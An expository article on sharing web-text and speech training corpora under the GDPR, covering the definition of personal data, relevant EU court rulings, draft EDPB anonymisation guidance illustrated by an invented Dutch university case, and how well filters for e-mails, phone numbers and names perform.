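# Sharing Language-Model Training Corpora under the GDPR: Personal Data in Web Text and Recorded Speech

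## What the GDPR regulates when a training corpus is shared

A training corpus is a large collection of text or transcribed speech from which a language model learns. Nearly every corpus contains information about real people, who write the web pages, are mentioned in them, or talk on the recordings. In Europe, the corpus therefore falls under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and sets the conditions under which organisations may handle information about living people. The GDPR has no chapter on corpora or language models, so anyone who wants to share a corpus has to work from general concepts, which are easier to apply to a shop's customer list than to ten million web pages that nobody has read.

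### How corpora come about, and where people appear in them

A web corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves the pages it finds. Many teams skip this step and take raw files from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes snapshots of the web. *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus for languages other than English, drew on almost 100 of these snapshots. Software then extracts the text from each page and discards menus and code. Filters remove adult sites, spam and pages in the wrong language, and deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The English web text for the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents, and deduplication reduced the 38.7 billion that remained at that stage to 9.7 billion. The team then keeps the finished corpus in house or publishes it for download.

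Some teams also look for personal information while preparing a corpus. For the Turkish model *MoganBert-TR* (2026), software masked this information in the same pass as the quality filters. *K2-V2* (2025) lists its removal as a separate step and reports that the step eliminates almost no documents. This would be expected if the software deletes an e-mail address from a page but keeps the rest, including any other information about the author or other people.

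A speech corpus is smaller than a web corpus and takes more manual work. Researchers record people, often in interviews, and transcribe the recordings. Software aligns the transcript with the audio, linking each word or sentence to a moment in the recording. Annotators then label features of the language, such as pauses and parts of speech, and of the speaker, such as age, birthplace and schooling. Unlike the maker of a web corpus, the researcher has usually met the speakers and has their signatures on file.

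The people in these collections differ in how much they know about their inclusion. Speakers know that someone recorded them, and people who write web pages know that they published something, though perhaps not that anyone copied it. Leaving out writers' names may not hide them. In *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, a checklist for researchers who work with language data, Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) point out that a web search can lead from a passage back to its author, as can writing style and habitual typing errors. The people whom others write or talk about often don't know they are included. For example, a speaker who describes her mother's illness puts the mother's health information on the recording, even though the mother has not signed any form.

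### An invented case

The running example is an invented case. A public Dutch university holds two corpora. The first is 10 million Dutch web pages that it crawled from 40,000 sites in 2025. The second is 400 hours of interviews with 600 speakers, with transcripts. The university recorded the interviews from 2016 to 2018, and the speakers signed forms consenting to "linguistic research". A US company and a Canadian public university now ask for copies.

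### The vocabulary of the law

Article 4 of the GDPR defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom it calls the *data subject*. The information can be public and need not include a name. If nobody could identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply, but that test is hard to meet. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data-protection authorities, notes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the GDPR still applies to the personal data in a mixed dataset. For example, it covers a cook's biography in the university's web corpus even though it does not cover the recipe beside it. Because the university has no reliable way to sort its 10 million pages, it has to plan as if the GDPR covered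 the whole corpus.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for *special-category data*. These include data that reveal a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify a person. Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and research that EU or national law permits with suitable safeguards. Article 10 separately restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, which matters for any crawl that includes local news.

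*Processing* means almost anything done with personal data, from collection to deletion. The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how the data are processed, and two that decide together are *joint controllers*. A *processor* handles the data for a controller and on its instructions. The Dutch university is the controller of both its corpora, and a hosting firm that only stores them for it is a processor. The US company wants the text for its own models, so it would become a controller in its own right.

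Every controller needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests that the data subject's interests do not outweigh. Processing special-category data also requires an Article 9 exception.

Article 5 adds principles that apply whatever the legal basis. The controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse them in incompatible ways, although Article 5 treats later scientific research as compatible if the safeguards of Article 89 are in place. It may hold only the data the purpose requires (data minimisation). It must keep the data accurate and secure, and may not store them in identifiable form longer than necessary, though it may keep them longer for research.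 It must also be able to demonstrate that it meets all these requirements (accountability), a duty that is difficult to meet for web corpora. The EDPB acknowledges that both scrapers and recipients may find it hard to determine whose data a dataset contains, but it still holds them to this duty.

Data subjects have the right to ask the controller what data it holds about them, obtain a copy, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have data erased or object to its use. The controller normally has one month to respond. If it has shared the data, Article 19 also requires it to tell each recipient about any correction or erasure, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

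### Data that are already public

Data-protection law still applies to personal data on a web page that anyone can read. The Court of Justice (2008), the EU's highest court, addressed published data in *Satamedia*, a case about Finnish tax records. A company had for years collected public tax data and printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper. It passed the data on CD-ROM to an associated company, Satamedia, which arranged a service that let anyone request a person's income by text message for about two euros. The Court held that all this was processing of personal data, even where the files contained only information that the media had already published. It reasoned that otherwise a state could remove the legal protection of data simply by publishing them.

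The CD-ROMs are the closest thing in the case to a shared corpus. According to the summary in the legal database Lexploria, the law covered the onward transfer of the discs for commercial use independently of the text-message service. The Court applied the 1995 directive, which the GDPR has since replaced, but the GDPR kept its definition of processing almost word for word.

The ruling allowed an exception for journalism, which the Court of Justice interpreted broadly. It can cover profit-making firms outside the media, provided that their sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. It would be hard to show that a corpus assembled to train models meets that condition.

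Whether data is already public still affects what people can reasonably expect to happen to it, and whether the Article 9 exception for data that someone has manifestly made public applies. That exception requires the data subject to have published the data, so it does not cover a blogger's account of a colleague's depression. In the EDPB's view, posting on an open page is not consent to scraping for a specific purpose. The EDPB also does not treat the absence of a robots.txt file, which site operators use to ask crawlers to stay away, as consent.

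### Why a right to train is not a right to redistribute

Article 4(2) defines processing to include collection, storage, use and "disclosure by transmission, dissemination or otherwise making available". Crawling pages, storing them, training on them, publishing them and downloading them are therefore separate operations, and each needs its own justification.

The Court of Justice explained the consequences of this in *Fashion ID* (2019). Fashion ID, an online clothing shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked on it or had an account. The Court held that Fashion ID was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had helped decide why and how that happened. It was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Each company needed its own legitimate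 interest for the operations they carried out together.

The judgment concerned joint controllers and a website button rather than a corpus, so it does not settle the university's case outright, but regulators reason the same way about datasets. When a developer trains on text that someone else has scraped, the EDPB treats each of them as responsible, in principle, for its own processing. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, holds in *AI system development* (2026) that whoever uploads a dataset is responsible for publishing it lawfully, while whoever reuses it must check that it is not manifestly unlawful and then comply with the GDPR independently.

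Training and publishing also differ in who can see the data. Training on a developer's own servers exposes the pages to software and a few employees, while publishing them exposes them to everyone, including somebody searching for a particular name, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer can normally train a model without giving the text to anyone else. Article 25(2) requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, and an open download link makes the data accessible in this way. The provision governs defaults and does not ban publication, but a holder who wants an open release needs a reason for the release itself.

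One reason to share a corpus is that other scientists cannot repeat an experiment without its data. Rogers and colleagues describe reproducibility as the principle that favours maximum sharing, while privacy and transparency favour less. Whether the full text is needed, and on what terms, depends on the recipient. Complying with the GDPR does not provide permission under copyright or a website's terms of use.

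### Holders outside Europe

Under Article 3, the GDPR can apply to an organisation on either of two main grounds. The first is that the organisation processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) add that the data subjects' location and nationality do not matter under this ground, and give the example of a French firm whose car-sharing app serves only Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The Dutch university must therefore comply with the GDPR for everything in its corpora, including a page by a Dutch speaker in Suriname.

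The second route concerns organisations with no establishment in the EU. The GDPR applies to them if they process data about people in the Union and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)*, handling data about someone in the Union must also involve some targeting of people there. Online collection or analysis does not automatically count as monitoring; that depends on the controller's purpose, and especially on any later profiling of individuals. The guidelines contradict Rogers and colleagues, who claim that the GDPR applies to the data of people in the EU wherever anyone processes it, and so covers most large web-crawled resources.

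The answer could differ for the two applicants. If the US company sells a Dutch-language assistant to customers in the Netherlands, there is a good argument that training it on Dutch pages relates to that offer. The company would then probably also have to appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27. The Canadian university resembles a Swiss one in the EDPB's examples. The GDPR covers the summer courses that the Swiss university advertises at German and Austrian universities, but not its ordinary master's admissions, even though students from the EU may apply. A Canadian linguist who studies Dutch syntax and offers nothing to people in Europe would most likely fall outside the GDPR.

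In either case, the Dutch university is still bound by the GDPR when it sends the data. Sending the data to a separate controller outside the European Economic Area is a *transfer*, for which the GDPR sets further conditions.

### Which texts bind

The GDPR is, in its own closing words, ["binding in its entirety and directly applicable"](European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016))

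 in every member state. National law fills the gaps that it leaves open, several of them for research. Rulings of the Court of Justice settle what the articles mean, and national courts and authorities have to follow them.

EDPB guidelines and CNIL recommendations are worth following because they show how the authorities intend to apply the law, but they rank below the law itself, and a court may disagree with them. A Dutch university also answers to the Dutch authority, not to the French CNIL. Draft guidelines call for more caution because the final versions may differ. The EDPB adopted its scraping guidelines for public consultation on 7 July 2026. They cover only private bodies and exclude those that scrape only to supply datasets to others, so a public university can use them only by analogy. Two other EDPB guidelines from 2026 that are relevant to corpora are also consultation drafts,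 and a corpus holder should check for later versions before relying on any of the three.

The GDPR amendments proposed in the Digital Omnibus are not yet binding. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

### The order of the decisions

The Dutch university must first establish whether its corpora contain personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous ones. If they do, it should work out what it can remove from the web text and how far it can disguise the speakers, since whatever it removes needs no further justification. It needs a legal basis for sharing the rest, which means deciding whether it can share the web pages without consent and what "linguistic research" covers in the case of the interviews. It then has to decide what to tell the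 people concerned and how to handle an objection that arrives after it has sent out copies. Next, it needs agreements with the two recipients and must meet the conditions for sending data to the United States and Canada. Last, it chooses whether to offer an open download, a download after approval, or access on a computer system from which nobody can copy the data. Problems at this stage can require it to revisit an earlier one, because a legal basis that would not support an open download may well support supervised access for one research group.

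## Testing whether a corpus contains personal data

The GDPR applies to a corpus if anything in it relates to a person whom somebody could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. The main difficulty is deciding whose ability to identify the person counts. The university knows the names of its 600 speakers, a linguist in Canada does not, and a speaker's cousin might recognise him from one anecdote. The Court of Justice has addressed this question in three judgments, and the EDPB has drafted a procedure for applying those judgments.

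### Who has to be able to identify the person

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), a visitor to German federal websites sued to stop them from keeping his IP address. The address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each connection, and only his internet provider could match it to his name. German lawyers disagreed about whether such an address was personal data for everybody once one party could make the match (the "objective" view), or only for the provider and not for the websites (the "relative" view). The Court followed the relative view in asking what the website operator could do, but it included help that the operator could lawfully get from others. If the operator had legal means of obtaining the provider's records, the address was personal data in its hands too. A means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour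 that the risk of identification is insignificant in reality.

*OC v Commission* (2024) is closer to a web corpus, because it concerned a published text that named nobody. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, had issued a press release accusing a "promising young scientist" of fraud. It gave her gender, her nationality, the funder and approximate size of her grant, and the fact that her father worked at the Greek university hosting the project. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the press release contained no personal data, partly because an average reader could not have identified her from it. The Court of Justice disagreed, because people in her field could have recognised her from the combination of details, and a stranger could have looked through the 70 or so Greek projects on the funder's website. She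 did not have to prove that anyone had identified her. After the case went back, the General Court ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000, according to the EU's fundamental-rights agency (*CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment*, 2025). Local news pages often give this much detail about suspects or accident victims they do not name.

The Court considered the position of a recipient in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random 33-digit code instead of a name. Only the SRB could link a code to a person. The SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte, which led to complaints. The European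 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform the commenters. The SRB argued that Deloitte had not received personal data.

The Court first held that an opinion, as an expression of someone's thinking, necessarily relates to the person who holds it. A forum post arguing about tax policy therefore relates to its author even if it contains no facts about the author's life.

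The Court then rejected the EDPS's position that coded data are personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, because the SRB lost on the duty to inform in any case. That duty arises when a controller collects the data, so that people can decide whether to hand them over. The Court therefore assessed it from the SRB's point of view at collection, when the SRB knew who everyone was. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as a win for the relative view. However, the judgment mainly benefits recipients, since the original holder keeps its duties towards the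 people whose data it collected.

*OC* and *EDPS v SRB* concerned the regulation that binds EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's, and the Court interprets the two definitions in the same way.

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

The SRB had pseudonymised its comments. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. Data are anonymous if nobody whose means count could identify the person. The university would pseudonymise its interviews by replacing speakers' names with codes. The transcripts would remain personal data for the university as long as it kept the list of names.

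Destroying the list would not necessarily make the transcripts anonymous, because a man may still be recognisable from what he says about his job, village and family. Codes also make some kinds of identification easier. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* notes that pseudonymisation can help to link records about the same individual from different sources. If a speaker's code stays the same throughout a corpus, a linguist can use it to study that speaker's grammar, but anyone else can also use it to collect everything the speaker revealed.

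### The EDPB's two questions

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) reduces the law to two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether the holder has identified that person or could do so. If the answer to either is no, the data is anonymous. The answers can differ from one holder to another.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record is about the patient. The value of a house relates to its owner when the authorities use it to set her taxes. Taxi locations collected to plan routes relate to the drivers if they also show when each driver takes a break. Most corpus text passes this first test easily, since a post relates to its author and to anyone it describes. Statistics can also relate to individuals if someone can trace them back to those people, as might be possible with a word-frequency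 list that contains a rare surname.

The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing that person from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. One of the EDPB's examples is "the one with the northern accent", a description that a dialect corpus could supply for every speaker. For data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero.

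The holder must then decide whose perspective to use, and the EDPB suggests asking for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. If a hospital sends patient records without names to an institute that does its own research and takes no instructions from the hospital, whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients. If a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's behalf, the shop's perspective applies to both. A firm that the university hires to align transcripts with audio would therefore be handling personal data even if it saw only codes. The Canadian university, working for its own purposes, could at least argue from its own perspective.

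When assessing what means someone has to identify people in a dataset, the EDPB looks at the data, the restrictions on access, the other information available, the cost of getting that information and the state of technology. It advises against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. Depending on the circumstances, the assessment may need to consider neighbours, journalists, dishonest employees, intelligence agencies and criminals.

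A holder can carry out the assessment in two ways. In the contextual approach, it examines what each relevant party could do to identify someone. This follows the legal standard exactly, but the holder may wrongly conclude that data are anonymous because it has overlooked somebody's means of identification. In the simplified approach, the holder ignores differences between parties and asks whether identification is possible for anyone. It may then treat some anonymous data as personal, which is the safer mistake. The EDPB suggests that combining the two may often help. A holder might start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if it finds a way to identify someone, or go straight to the contextual approach if it can quickly rule out the theoretical methods in practice. A complainant cannot use a failed simplified test as proof that a holder has broken the law.

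### Applying the three criteria to a post and a transcript

Both approaches use the same three technical criteria, which the EDPB has revised from its predecessor's 2014 opinion. Two invented passages show how the criteria apply to language data. In the web corpus, a forum user writes that she is a midwife in a village of 900 people and has given up beekeeping since her doctor diagnosed a severe allergy. In the interview corpus, a man says that he took over his father's ferry at nineteen, that the crossing closed when a bridge opened in 2003, and that his brother has not spoken to him since. The university has deleted the woman's username and replaced the man's name with a code.

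A dataset meets the **No Record Isolation** criterion if it contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single individual. A "record" means everything in the dataset known to relate to the same individual, so all the posts by one forum user can form a single record. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes one of the draft's examples, a table with the sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis of five patients, which fails because every combination in it is unique.

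Free text nearly always fails too, because two people rarely write or say the same paragraph. The ferryman's record also contains the rest of his interview, which lasts about 40 minutes if it is of average length, and whatever the university noted about his age, birthplace and schooling.

If the test fails, the next step is to ask whether the unique record allows someone to single out the person. PPC Land also reports the example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing in them leads to an identifiable person, so the survey can still be anonymous. The midwife is easier to identify than the cinema-goers because a village of 900 people has few midwives and their patients know them. Anyone who remembers the crossing could probably name the ferryman.

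**No linkage** means that nobody could match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset. In the draft's example, a board-game shop removes customers' names from its purchase records, then checks the records against a public website where players list the games they own.

For web text, the other dataset is the web. Searching for one sentence from the midwife's post may lead to the original page, which shows her username, and from there to her other posts. Even a post that says only that its author grows tomatoes from seed could fail in this way while the page is online. Altering a few details is not a reliable fix. The EDPB warns that inaccurate data may still leak information in unexpected ways.

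A search for the ferryman's sentences would find nothing if nobody has published the interview, but a search for the facts in it might find a local newspaper report of the last crossing that names him. The EDPB considers that answers to an opinion survey may well meet the criterion if they come without traceable demographic details. Speech corpora usually include such details, because researchers want to compare speakers by age and region. If the data can be linked to other information, the holder tests the combined information against all three criteria again. If the link leads directly to an identifiable person, as the newspaper report would, the data are personal, at least for anyone reasonably likely to make that link.

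**No Inference.** An inference violates this criterion only if it is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable individual. It is meaningful if its use could affect that individual's rights and interests and if it depends on the dataset, meaning that it could not be drawn from general knowledge or population data. For example, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain attributes often default, and conclude that a new applicant is a bad risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal data about the applicant.

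The EDPB offers a way to tell whether an inference about a person comes from the population or relies on that person's own data. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without anything about that person, and *A* the anonymisation process. The inference comes from the population if it works equally well from *A(D)* and *A(D′)*, and relies on the person's own data if it works only from *A(D)*.

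One might learn from the web corpus that people with severe allergies tend to give up beekeeping, and this would remain true without the midwife's post. Removing the post would also remove her own diagnosis, so a patient who recognises her and reads about it has drawn a specific and meaningful inference. The same applies to the ferryman's quarrel, which is also information about his brother. Learning that a person is in the dataset can be enough for such an inference. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset about the members of a rowing club. A corpus of people who stammer would reveal something more sensitive about each speaker.

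In its summary, the EDPB allows the holder of a dataset that meets all three criteria to consider it "safely" anonymous, but in later paragraphs it says only that such a dataset "may be regarded as anonymous". This difference will seldom matter for running text, which rarely meets all three criteria.

### How sharing changes the result

A transcript can be anonymous while access is restricted but become personal data when it is published. The EDPB describes a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Somebody who knew these details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could find the diagnosis. The institute concludes that the risk is insignificant because the table is well protected and the people who know who took part are very unlikely to see it. Publishing the table would remove the basis for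 that conclusion. Friends and relatives of the university's speakers know who gave an interview, and if anyone could download the corpus, they could look for the right transcript. The holder of an open corpus therefore has to consider the means of identification available to everyone who might download it.

Giving a copy to one recipient is safer only if the recipient does not pass it on. Under paragraph 21 of the draft, which follows *EDPS v SRB*, data become personal if the recipient is reasonably likely to pass them on and "it cannot be ruled out" that the next holder could identify someone. They are then personal for that transfer and for the next holder's use of them, and indirectly for the party that passed them on. This standard is stricter than the rest of the test, which treats data as anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant. If the Canadian linguists intend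 to publish the transcripts alongside a journal article, they cannot treat the transcripts as anonymous merely because they do not recognise anyone in them.

A corpus holder cannot declare a corpus anonymous just because the recipient has signed a contract promising not to identify anybody. In *Breyer* the Court disregarded means of identification that the law prohibits, but paragraph 34 of the draft does not give a contractual ban the same effect. Parties can revise or ignore a contract, so the EDPB accepts contractual terms only as a complement to technical measures, and only if they are reliable, verifiable and enforceable. Even a statutory ban is not enough if there is sufficient evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it, for instance because nobody monitors compliance. A ban on onward sharing can still make it less likely that copies reach other people.

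Anonymity is harder to establish for a larger dataset. Under paragraph 36, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. If the parts are not handled separately, one identifiable person brings the entire dataset under the GDPR. A method of identification can therefore succeed by finding a single person, although a lucky guess does not count if the guesser cannot tell which guess was right. The university cannot reliably sort its ten million pages, so it would have to be confident that the likelihood of identification is insignificant for each of a very large number of people.

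Identification also takes less effort than it used to. In paragraphs 92 and 93, the EDPB observes that most documented techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and expects AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to reduce the time and cost further. Agents may also speed up the search for scattered public information. These changes bear directly on the "disproportionate effort" test. In *OC*, the Court thought it reasonable for a curious reader to go through 70 project descriptions by hand, and an agent could go through thousands. Anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, so the EDPB recommends periodic reassessment. It does not, however, expect holders to redo assessments made under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines appeared.

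### Objections from both sides

Some critics find the test too hard to use. The essay *Anonymisation After SRB* (2026) approves of the EDPB's legal reasoning but calls the list of possible attackers "adversarial sprawl" and asks for clearer rules on when a holder must consider each kind. It also objects that the draft undervalues the combined effect of contracts, audits and access controls, and that it leaves open how often to reassess and who is responsible once data have been passed on. The draft gives a small company or research consortium the right questions but no recognised way to show that it has answered them. The essay proposes a legal presumption of anonymity for defined recipients and purposes, which a holder would earn through documented testing, controlled access and independent audits.

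The opposite objection is that protection weakens if the test depends on who holds the data. The EDPB made this argument in *EDPS v SRB*, where it supported the EDPS. It warned that if data stop being personal when they reach a recipient without the key, controllers could put them beyond the law even where the recipient's use exposes people to significant risks, and anyone could publish pseudonymised data or send them abroad without restriction. The Court answered that such data become personal again when someone passes them to a third party who may be able to identify people. PPC Land reports that the EDPB and the EDPS have since objected to a clause in the proposed GDPR amendments because they think it contradicts this part of the ruling. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026), from the same newsletter as *Anonymisation After SRB*, describes much of the criticism from civil society as "politically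 understandable, but legally poor". It argues that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will go on processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements.

For open releases, the Court's answer seems sufficient, because a public corpus reaches people who can identify those in it. The answer is less satisfactory when a recipient keeps its copy and later gains the means to identify someone, perhaps through a leak elsewhere or a better search tool. The data would then become personal data for that recipient, but someone would have to notice the change, and the EDPB describes periodic reassessment only as good practice. A firm rule on when to reassess would partly answer both objections.

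### The university's two corpora

Neither objection makes much difference to the Dutch university's result. Its web pages contain names, and many passages without names can be traced to their source with a search engine. The pages are therefore personal data for the university, and would be for the US company too. The interviews are personal data for the university because it knows who the speakers are. The Canadian university could argue that coded transcripts are anonymous in its hands, as the SRB argued for Deloitte, but these transcripts contain life stories, whereas Deloitte received short comments on a bank valuation. The recordings also contain the speakers' voices, which are themselves identifying. Even if the argument succeeded, it would mainly help the Canadian university, since the Dutch university would still have to treat its data as personal and comply with the GDPR.

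The university may be able to produce anonymous data from the corpora, such as frequency counts of common words and constructions. Producing it would itself be processing of personal data and would need a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that this basis is the same as for the earlier processing if the activity and purposes have not changed. The university should keep a record of how it tested the result. It should also not describe a corpus as "anonymous" or "de-identified" on a download page if people in it are still identifiable, which the EDPB specifically warns against.

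## Removing personal data from web text

Software can remove much of the personal data from a web corpus, though probably not enough to make the corpus anonymous. The holder usually starts before the crawl by deciding which sites to leave out. After the crawl, programs search the text for information with a fixed format, such as e-mail addresses, and trained models look for names and other identifying phrases. The holder then deletes, masks or replaces the personal data found, removes duplicate pages, and checks a random sample by hand. A university that has already finished its crawl can still exclude whole sites by deleting them from the corpus.

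### Leaving out whole sites

In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB asks developers to decide before collection which personal data they do not need. It suggests precise collection criteria and an inventory of the data. It also advises against scraping sites that by their nature hold sensitive information, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and sites that use technical means to keep scrapers out. Large volumes are not a problem in themselves if the purpose requires the data.

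HPLT, a European academic project that publishes web text in almost 200 languages, removes some personal data at scale. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the second release, for which the team dropped a list of sites that mostly contained automatically generated phone numbers and addresses before extracting any text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, for which the team applied robots.txt files retroactively to pages from the Internet Archive. If a site had barred crawlers from a page at any time during a crawl that lasted years, the team left the page out. It also discarded every document in which a scanner found leaked credentials.

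Excluding a list of bad sites does not remove personal data that a good site publishes by mistake. The Dutch broadcaster NOS investigated municipalities that had put insufficiently anonymised documents online, including Voorschoten, a town near The Hague. According to the municipality's *Municipality Takes Immediate Action Following NOS Investigation into Personal Data*, an appendix from 2020 gave the names, addresses, birth dates and passport details of three directors of a local relief fund. The municipality corrected the error, but a crawler that had visited earlier would still have the old version.

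### Matching fixed formats

The usual tool for finding e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and similar data is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a string of characters, such as letters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. Recall and precision measure how well such a filter works. For e-mail addresses, recall is the share of real addresses that the filter finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are e-mail addresses. The F1 score combines the two.

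*StarCoder* (2023), which documents a code-writing model, reports precision, recall and F1 for filters tested on a set of annotated code files. The e-mail filter reached 96.2% precision and 97.5% recall, but only after the team had corrected its search pattern using mistakes found on the same test. Before the correction, its F1 was 81.8%. The filter for IP addresses had 71.3% precision and 87.7% recall. The filter for secret keys, which work like passwords, missed about half of them, and fewer than 4% of its matches were correct. Trained models did better than the filters on all three types of data.

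People write telephone numbers in many ways, which makes them harder to match. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) ran Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio on about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of openly licensed text. With its default settings, Presidio identified on average 55–60% of the texts that contained a phone number. Custom patterns raised this to 85%. A Dutch holder should therefore write and test patterns for Dutch numbers instead of relying on a tool's defaults. The Dutch citizen service number is easier to match, because it has nine digits and a built-in check that about ten in eleven random nine-digit strings fail.

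Removing personal data by pattern matching can also delete a lot of other text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used regular expressions to estimate how many e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses ten training corpora contained, and checked random samples of 100 matches by hand. The English part of a multilingual web corpus, mC4-en, had the most, with an estimated 201 million e-mail addresses, 4 billion phone numbers and 97.8 million IP addresses. Only 66% of its phone-number matches were correct, compared with 92% in C4, a smaller English corpus, and 7% in a collection of image captions. Deleting every phone-number match from mC4-en would remove about one other string of digits, perhaps an order number, for every two phone numbers.

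Counts like these also do not cover names. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of images and captions scraped from the web, looked for faces and names instead. It avoided calling them "personal data" because the legal definition depends on which law applies.

### What the large open corpora removed

The makers of many open corpora removed only information with a fixed format, and not always all of it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the team anonymised e-mail addresses and public IP addresses in the public release of FineWeb, an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model whose makers used FineWeb's multilingual successor, FineWeb2, warns that names and phone numbers may still be present. Langlais and colleagues also covered phone numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses.

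To build *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens, the team searched web pages for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page had one to five of these, the team replaced each with a label. If it had six or more, the team removed the whole page, reasoning that a page full of contact details is likely to expose other personal information too. In the web-crawl part of the corpus, the team replaced details in 0.02% of documents and removed 0.001%.

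The HPLT team searched for personal information but left it in the text. Each document comes with a list of the passages that a detection tool flagged, and Oepen and colleagues expect users to mask those passages or drop the documents. Users can see what the tool flagged and choose how to handle it. But the project still discloses the data to everyone who downloads the corpus, and the list would make phone numbers faster to harvest. A holder bound by the GDPR would do better to mask the flagged passages before sharing the text.

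Some earlier projects relied more on people. Burchell and colleagues cite ROOTS, a multilingual corpus from 2022, as an example of human audit and curation, which they say is difficult to scale. In GPT-NL, a project to build a Dutch-English language model, staff first review each dataset and provider, and software then anonymises or removes personal information about people who are not public figures (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025, *Data Curation Pipeline*).

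### Finding names and identifying phrases

Regular expressions are of little use for finding names. "Visser", for example, is a common Dutch surname and also the word for a fisherman, and only the context shows which is meant. Named-entity recognition software finds names using a model trained on text in which people have labelled them.

How well a tool finds names in text depends on the language and the model. Oepen and colleagues tested models on WikiAnn, a benchmark of names in Wikipedia text. Their own models, each trained on one language, averaged an F1 of 90.5% over 57 languages, against 78.8% for the multilingual model mT5-base. The gap was small in English (82.1% against 77.6%) but very large in Finnish (90.3% against 1.8%). The Finnish result looks more like a failed training run than a real difference between the models, but a corpus holder who had not tested the tool on Finnish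 would not have noticed the problem. Names are probably harder to find in forum posts, which have misspellings and missing capitals, than in an encyclopedia.

Good average recall can also hide a group of people whose names the software keeps missing. If the software was trained on text with few Turkish or Surinamese names, it might mask most people called De Vries in a Dutch corpus but miss many called Yılmaz. The holder should therefore measure recall separately for different types of name. Little research will help with this, since most studies of privacy in language models concern English, as Saha and Sinha (2025) point out in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*.

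Words other than names can also identify people. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) defines an indirect identifier as a word that occurs in only one person's data. If only one patient's records contain "vertebra", the word points to that patient. A program can easily find such words, but the definition works poorly on web text. Dutch writers keep forming new compound words, so the program would flag many harmless ones. It would also miss the village midwife from the previous section, since "midwife" and "beekeeping" are both common words. Her post contains no name or number, so none of the methods described so far would change it.

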